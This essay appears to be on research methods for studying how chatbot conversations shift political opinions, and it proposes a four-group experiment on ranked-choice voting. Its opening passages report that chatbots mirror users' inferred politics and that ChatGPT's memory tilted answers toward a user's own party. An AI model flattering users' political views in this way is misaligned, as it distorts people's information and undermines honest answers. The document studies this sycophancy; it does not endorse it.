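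A chatbot can also flatter a person's views only if it has some indication of what they are. Conlon and Schwardmann's suggested opening message told the chatbot which way the person was leaning, while the one in DeliberationBench gave no opinion. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored a user's politics more when they could infer them from the conversation. In everyday use, a chatbot may already have clues from earlier chats. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), CITP, a Princeton research centre, describes a test in the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users just before the US midterm elections. With the memory feature on, answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations more than with it off. The result is preliminary and the slant is very small, but users could encounter it in every political conversation they have with ChatGPT.

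### People who hadn't made up their minds

The spread of opinions can rise without any flattery. Suppose Lena starts at 2, Omar starts at 8, and two other people start at 5 because they have never thought about the issue. After talking with a chatbot, Lena moves to 3 and Omar to 7, while the undecided people move to 2 and 8. Lena and Omar are now closer together, much as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, but the group's standard deviation has risen from 2.1 to 2.5 because the two undecided people have formed opinions.

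This would also fit the almost unchanged gap between the parties if undecided Democrats and Republicans split in similar ways. Hewitt and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could check whether the extra spread came from people who began near the middle. If it came mainly from people who began near the ends of the scale, that would be evidence for flattery instead.

No one has tested whether the missing opponents or the flattery explains the difference between the polls and the conversations. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning people to discuss the same proposals with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that must give equal weight to reasons on both sides, or a person who disagrees. If the balanced chatbot narrowed the spread of opinion as much as the human opponent did, one-sided answers would be the more likely cause. If only the human opponent narrowed it,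 a chatbot would need more than balanced arguments to have the same effect as a deliberative poll.

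## How should a study separate belief from wording?

None of the experiments described so far tested people's opinions, knowledge, reasons and actions all together after the same conversation, so each leaves several explanations open. The study proposed below would test all four, but nobody has run it.

Ranked-choice voting is a good subject because people's views on it can change and stay changed. In June 2023, more than 500 Americans took part in an online deliberative poll on electoral reform. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's follow-up report, *America in One Room*, support for ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries rose from 44% to 53% and was still at 49% three months later. The change was significant compared with the control group. If a ten-minute chat had no lasting effect, the reason wouldn't be that views on this question are impossible to change.

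### Four groups

Costello and colleagues removed one ingredient of the conversation at a time, and the same approach would work here. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four activities, each lasting about ten minutes:

1. Discussion: an AI argues for ranked-choice voting, using accurate facts, and responds to whatever the participant writes.
2. Text: the participant reads the arguments the AI made in someone else's discussion, edited into an article.
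3. Wording help: the participant writes down their own view and an AI improves the phrasing, without adding reasons or making the view sound stronger.
4. Unrelated chat: the participant talks with an AI about travel.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Discussion and unrelated chat | The whole effect of discussing the subject with an AI |
| Text and unrelated chat | The arguments, without any exchange |
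| Discussion and text | The exchange: getting answers to one's own points and having to reply |
| Wording help and unrelated chat | Thinking about one's own view and getting better words for it |
| Discussion and wording help | New arguments and debate, beyond thinking about the subject and finding words for it |

The article that readers get has to match the AI discussion closely. Zhu and colleagues compared debates with an AI to essays that people wrote alone, so they couldn't separate the effect of the AI partner from that of the back-and-forth. In this design, each reader would get the arguments from a discussion the AI had with a randomly chosen person who started with a similar opinion. The article would still answer that person's objections rather than the reader's, so the comparison would partly measure the effect of having one's own objections answered.

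The other two groups need checks too. Röttger and colleagues found that telling a model to preserve a writer's position didn't clearly stop it from overstating that position, so researchers would have to read the improved texts and reject any that added a reason or strengthened the view. In the travel group, researchers could tell the model to discuss only travel, as Hewitt and colleagues did. People who had just answered policy questions might otherwise have steered the chat back to policy.

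### What participants would answer, and when

| When | What researchers would measure |
|---|---|
| A week before the activity | Opinion, knowledge, reasons on both sides, one transfer question |
| Straight after it | Opinion first, then knowledge, reasons, a fresh objection and a new transfer question |
| A month later, without the transcript | Opinion first, then knowledge, reasons and another transfer question, and finally a chance to act |

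Before the first rating, everyone would read the same short explanation of how officials count ranked ballots, such as the one used in the 2023 poll. Otherwise, the discussion might teach some people what the system is, and their two ratings would be about different things.

Participants would give their opinion by rating three statements from Hewitt and colleagues' study on a scale from 0 to 100. These propose ranked-choice voting for local, state and congressional elections. Averaging the three ratings reduces random error. A fourth statement, also from the 2023 poll, is that ranked ballots give a truer picture of what the public thinks of every candidate. It would measure a belief separately from support for ranked-choice voting. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that the share of the poll's participants who agreed with this statement rose from 43% to 56% and was 51% three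 months later.

Researchers could adapt the knowledge questions in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room*. They would count the reasons a person gives for and against the proposal, whichever side the person is on. The transfer questions would ask about new cases, such as the club choosing a trip.

To measure action, the study would give participants a $2 bonus at the end, which they could keep or give to a group campaigning for or against ranked-choice voting. Offering it earlier could affect the later ratings, because someone who has given money to a cause may come to support it more.

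### Choosing the deciding measure in advance

Five measures taken at two times would give researchers up to ten chances to find an effect. If the discussion did nothing and the ten results were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one passed a 5% significance test.

The measures can also give different results. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the versions of the chatbot that changed ratings most weren't detectably better at getting signatures. Researchers who chose their main measure after seeing the results could pick the one that supported the conclusion they wanted.

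The best main measure is probably the average opinion rating a month later, compared between people who discussed the topic with the AI and people who had an unrelated chat. By then, politeness and the memory of a particular phrase should matter less. The reasons people give are a worse measure because people can repeat the AI's reasons without believing them, and donations are worse because they may come from people who already agreed. If the two groups' ratings don't differ after a month, the researchers should report that they found no lasting change of view, even if the discussion group gives more reasons.

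If the ratings differ significantly, the researchers would then compare scores on the last transfer question to see whether people can use the argument. Running this second test only when the first result is significant keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

This rule can miss sincere but temporary changes in belief. Someone might change her mind, hear a good counterargument two weeks later and change it back, and researchers would record no change.

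### Reading the results

The table compares the discussion group with the unrelated chat a month later, except where it says otherwise.

| Opinion rating | Knowledge and reasons | Transfer question | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | More of both | Better | Reasons persuaded people |
| Higher | No more of either | No better | Deference or compliance (answering to please) |
| Higher | More reasons only | No better | Deference, with borrowed arguments |
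| Higher straight afterwards only | Any result | Any result | Politeness, a reason briefly brought to mind, or a real change that faded |
| Unchanged | More of both | Better | Learning without a change of view |
| Unchanged | More reasons only | No better | New wording, or arguments learned by heart |
| Unchanged, but donations higher | Any result | Any result | Existing supporters moved to act |

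The wording-help group is useful for checking the second column because its members got better phrases but no new arguments. If their score for reasons rises as much as the discussion group's, the scorers are probably giving credit for better phrasing.

The average rating can stay the same even when some people's ratings rise and others' fall, so researchers should also check whether ratings spread out more than they did among people who had an unrelated chat.

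Averages can also mislead because a higher average rating and a better average transfer score could come from different people, with some deferring to the AI and others learning from it without changing their view. Researchers should count how many people both raised their rating and answered the transfer question correctly. If 30% of the discussion group raised their rating by at least 10 points and answered correctly, compared with 12% of the unrelated-chat group, the discussion increased the share who did both by 18 percentage points. That still wouldn't prove that understanding the argument caused the higher rating.

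### Why random assignment doesn't show which argument worked

The study would measure the effect of assigning people to a discussion. It wouldn't measure the effect of any particular thing the AI wrote, because participants help shape the conversation.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, give the example of researchers assigning a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange, while the troll makes it worse by answering with an insult. Their personalities lead to very different conversations and may also affect how they answer the survey.

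The arguments participants hear depend partly on what they type. One participant might ask what happens to votes for minor candidates and get a full explanation of wasted votes, while another might type "ok" three times and get a general overview. If people who heard about wasted votes ended up more favorable, the argument could have persuaded them, but curious people may also be more likely both to ask the question and to change their minds.

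Even when researchers choose a message at random, a message about wasted votes may also be longer, friendlier or fuller of facts than the alternative, and any of these differences could have caused the effect.

Fresh and Shin suggest several remedies:

- Researchers can limit their claims to what they assigned. They could say that discussing ranked-choice voting with a certain model, under certain instructions, raised support by 4 points. They would have to keep the model the same throughout and stop it from learning from earlier participants.
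- They can randomly choose a message during the conversation. When someone first objects that the ballot is complicated, software could decide at random whether the AI answers the objection or turns to wasted votes. The result would apply only to people who raise that objection. Nearly every conversation is unique, so researchers might also have to group similar ones, for example by how friendly they had been.
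- They can give the AI stronger instructions, such as to explain wasted votes to everyone, so that what people hear depends less on what they ask.
- They can restrict the messages to a fixed list, which makes conversations easier to compare but less like conversations.
- They can use assignment as a nudge. Suppose one set of instructions leads 80% of people to hear the argument and another leads 20% to hear it, and the first group's ratings end up 3 points higher. Dividing 3 by the difference of 0.6 gives an effect of 5 points among people who heard the argument only because of the instructions. This works only if the instructions affect ratings through that argument alone and don't make anyone less likely to hear it.

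None of these fully solves the problem, as Fresh and Shin acknowledge. The last is the least convincing here, because instructions that add an argument will usually change many other things about a conversation.

The text group would help a little more, because readers don't influence which transcript they get. If those who read about wasted votes move further than other readers, their own curiosity can't explain the difference. But the transcripts with that argument might also persuade in other ways, and reading someone else's conversation isn't the same as taking part in one.

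### How many people the study needs

The number depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

The 1.96 is for a 5% significance test. The 0.84 is for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With a standard deviation of 25 and a difference of 3 points, the study needs about 1,090 people per group.

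Much of that standard deviation comes from people starting with different opinions. Researchers who measure those opinions at the start can adjust for them, which multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the first and later ratings. If r is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36 and the study needs only about 390 people per group.

That figure is realistic for a rating taken straight after the activity, but the correlation will probably be lower after a month. If it is 0.7, the study needs about 560 people per group. If a quarter of participants don't return, it has to start with about 740 per group, or nearly 3,000 people across four groups. That sample would also be enough to detect a rise from 40% to about 48% in the share who answer the transfer question correctly.

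Three points is a sensible target for the deciding comparison, because in the large UK experiment about two-fifths of a conversation's effect, or between 3 and 4 points, remained after a month. But a study designed around that target would be far too small to compare conversation with a written message after a month. In the UK experiment, conversation beat a written message by only about 3 points immediately afterwards. If that gap fades at the same rate, detecting it after a month would take six or seven times as many people, so researchers should make that comparison on the day of the conversation.

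### Does asking first change the answer?

Asking people to rate their belief before the conversation as well as after it saves a lot of money, but the first rating might affect the second. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, tested this in six studies and found that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking once, with much more precision. Many researchers have since relied on that finding, but the larger experiments by Jordan and colleagues found that asking twice shrinks effects by about 20%.

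Asking for a first rating is still worthwhile, even if it shrinks a true difference of 3 points to a measured 2.4. Detecting that smaller difference straight after the activity would take about 610 people per group instead of 390, but without a first rating the study would need 1,090. For the test a month later, allowing for the shrinkage as well as dropout raises the starting number from 740 to about 1,160 per group.

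These figures apply to ratings. Asking people to list reasons and work through a transfer question could have a larger effect, because it makes them think about the subject before the study properly begins. Researchers could give those longer tasks to a random half of each group and see whether the two halves respond differently.

Researchers can't separate belief from wording by asking people afterwards whether they changed their minds. In Jordan and colleagues' experiments, only 39% of people whose answers had changed reported the change correctly. Half said their view had stayed about the same, and 11% said it had moved in the opposite direction.

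Each person should do only one of the activities, even though putting everyone through two in a row would save money. People can't unlearn an argument, so a discussion can still affect their ratings after the next activity. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows how such carryover can distort the results. Suppose a discussion raises ratings by 10 points, and 8 of those points remain after a travel chat that follows it. Half the sample has the discussion first, and the other half has the travel chat first. In the first round, ratings are 10 points higher after the discussion than after the travel chat. In the second round, when the halves swap activities, the difference is only 2 points. Averaging the two rounds gives an effect of 6 points instead of 10. Liu and Zhang also show that the usual test for carryover is less likely to detect it than the experiment is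 to detect an effect of the same size, so passing the test offers little reassurance.

### People who leave, and answers people didn't write

Losing people before random assignment makes a study more expensive and its sample less typical, but losing them afterwards can produce a false effect. Suppose the discussion changes nobody's mind and every group has an average rating of 50. If a fifth of the discussion group, with an average of 35, leave because the AI's arguments annoy them, the remaining people average almost 54, and the discussion seems to have raised support by nearly 4 points.

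Comparing first ratings would show whether the people who left had started lower than those who stayed. Researchers should report dropout separately for each group and invite everyone to the later surveys, even those who abandoned the chat after one message. They should also repeat the analysis assuming that everyone who left kept their original opinion. Costello and colleagues are a good model for reporting because they list how many people were excluded for each reason. Of the 2,082 people who entered their second experiment, 903 remained in the analysis, and only 26 were excluded because their final rating was missing.

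AI-written answers would invalidate the tests of reasons and transfer. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for everyone in their study of expert persuaders. Costello and colleagues had a language model flag answers that seemed incoherent, careless or written by AI.

Excluding people whose answers look AI-written could bias the results if researchers do it after the activity. People who have just talked with an AI about ranked-choice voting, or had one polish their paragraph, may use its phrases in answers they write themselves. Researchers would then exclude more people from those groups than from the others, especially those whose wording changed most. They should exclude people only for what they wrote before random assignment. For later answers, they can block pasting and record typing, then check whether the results change when they leave out suspicious answers.
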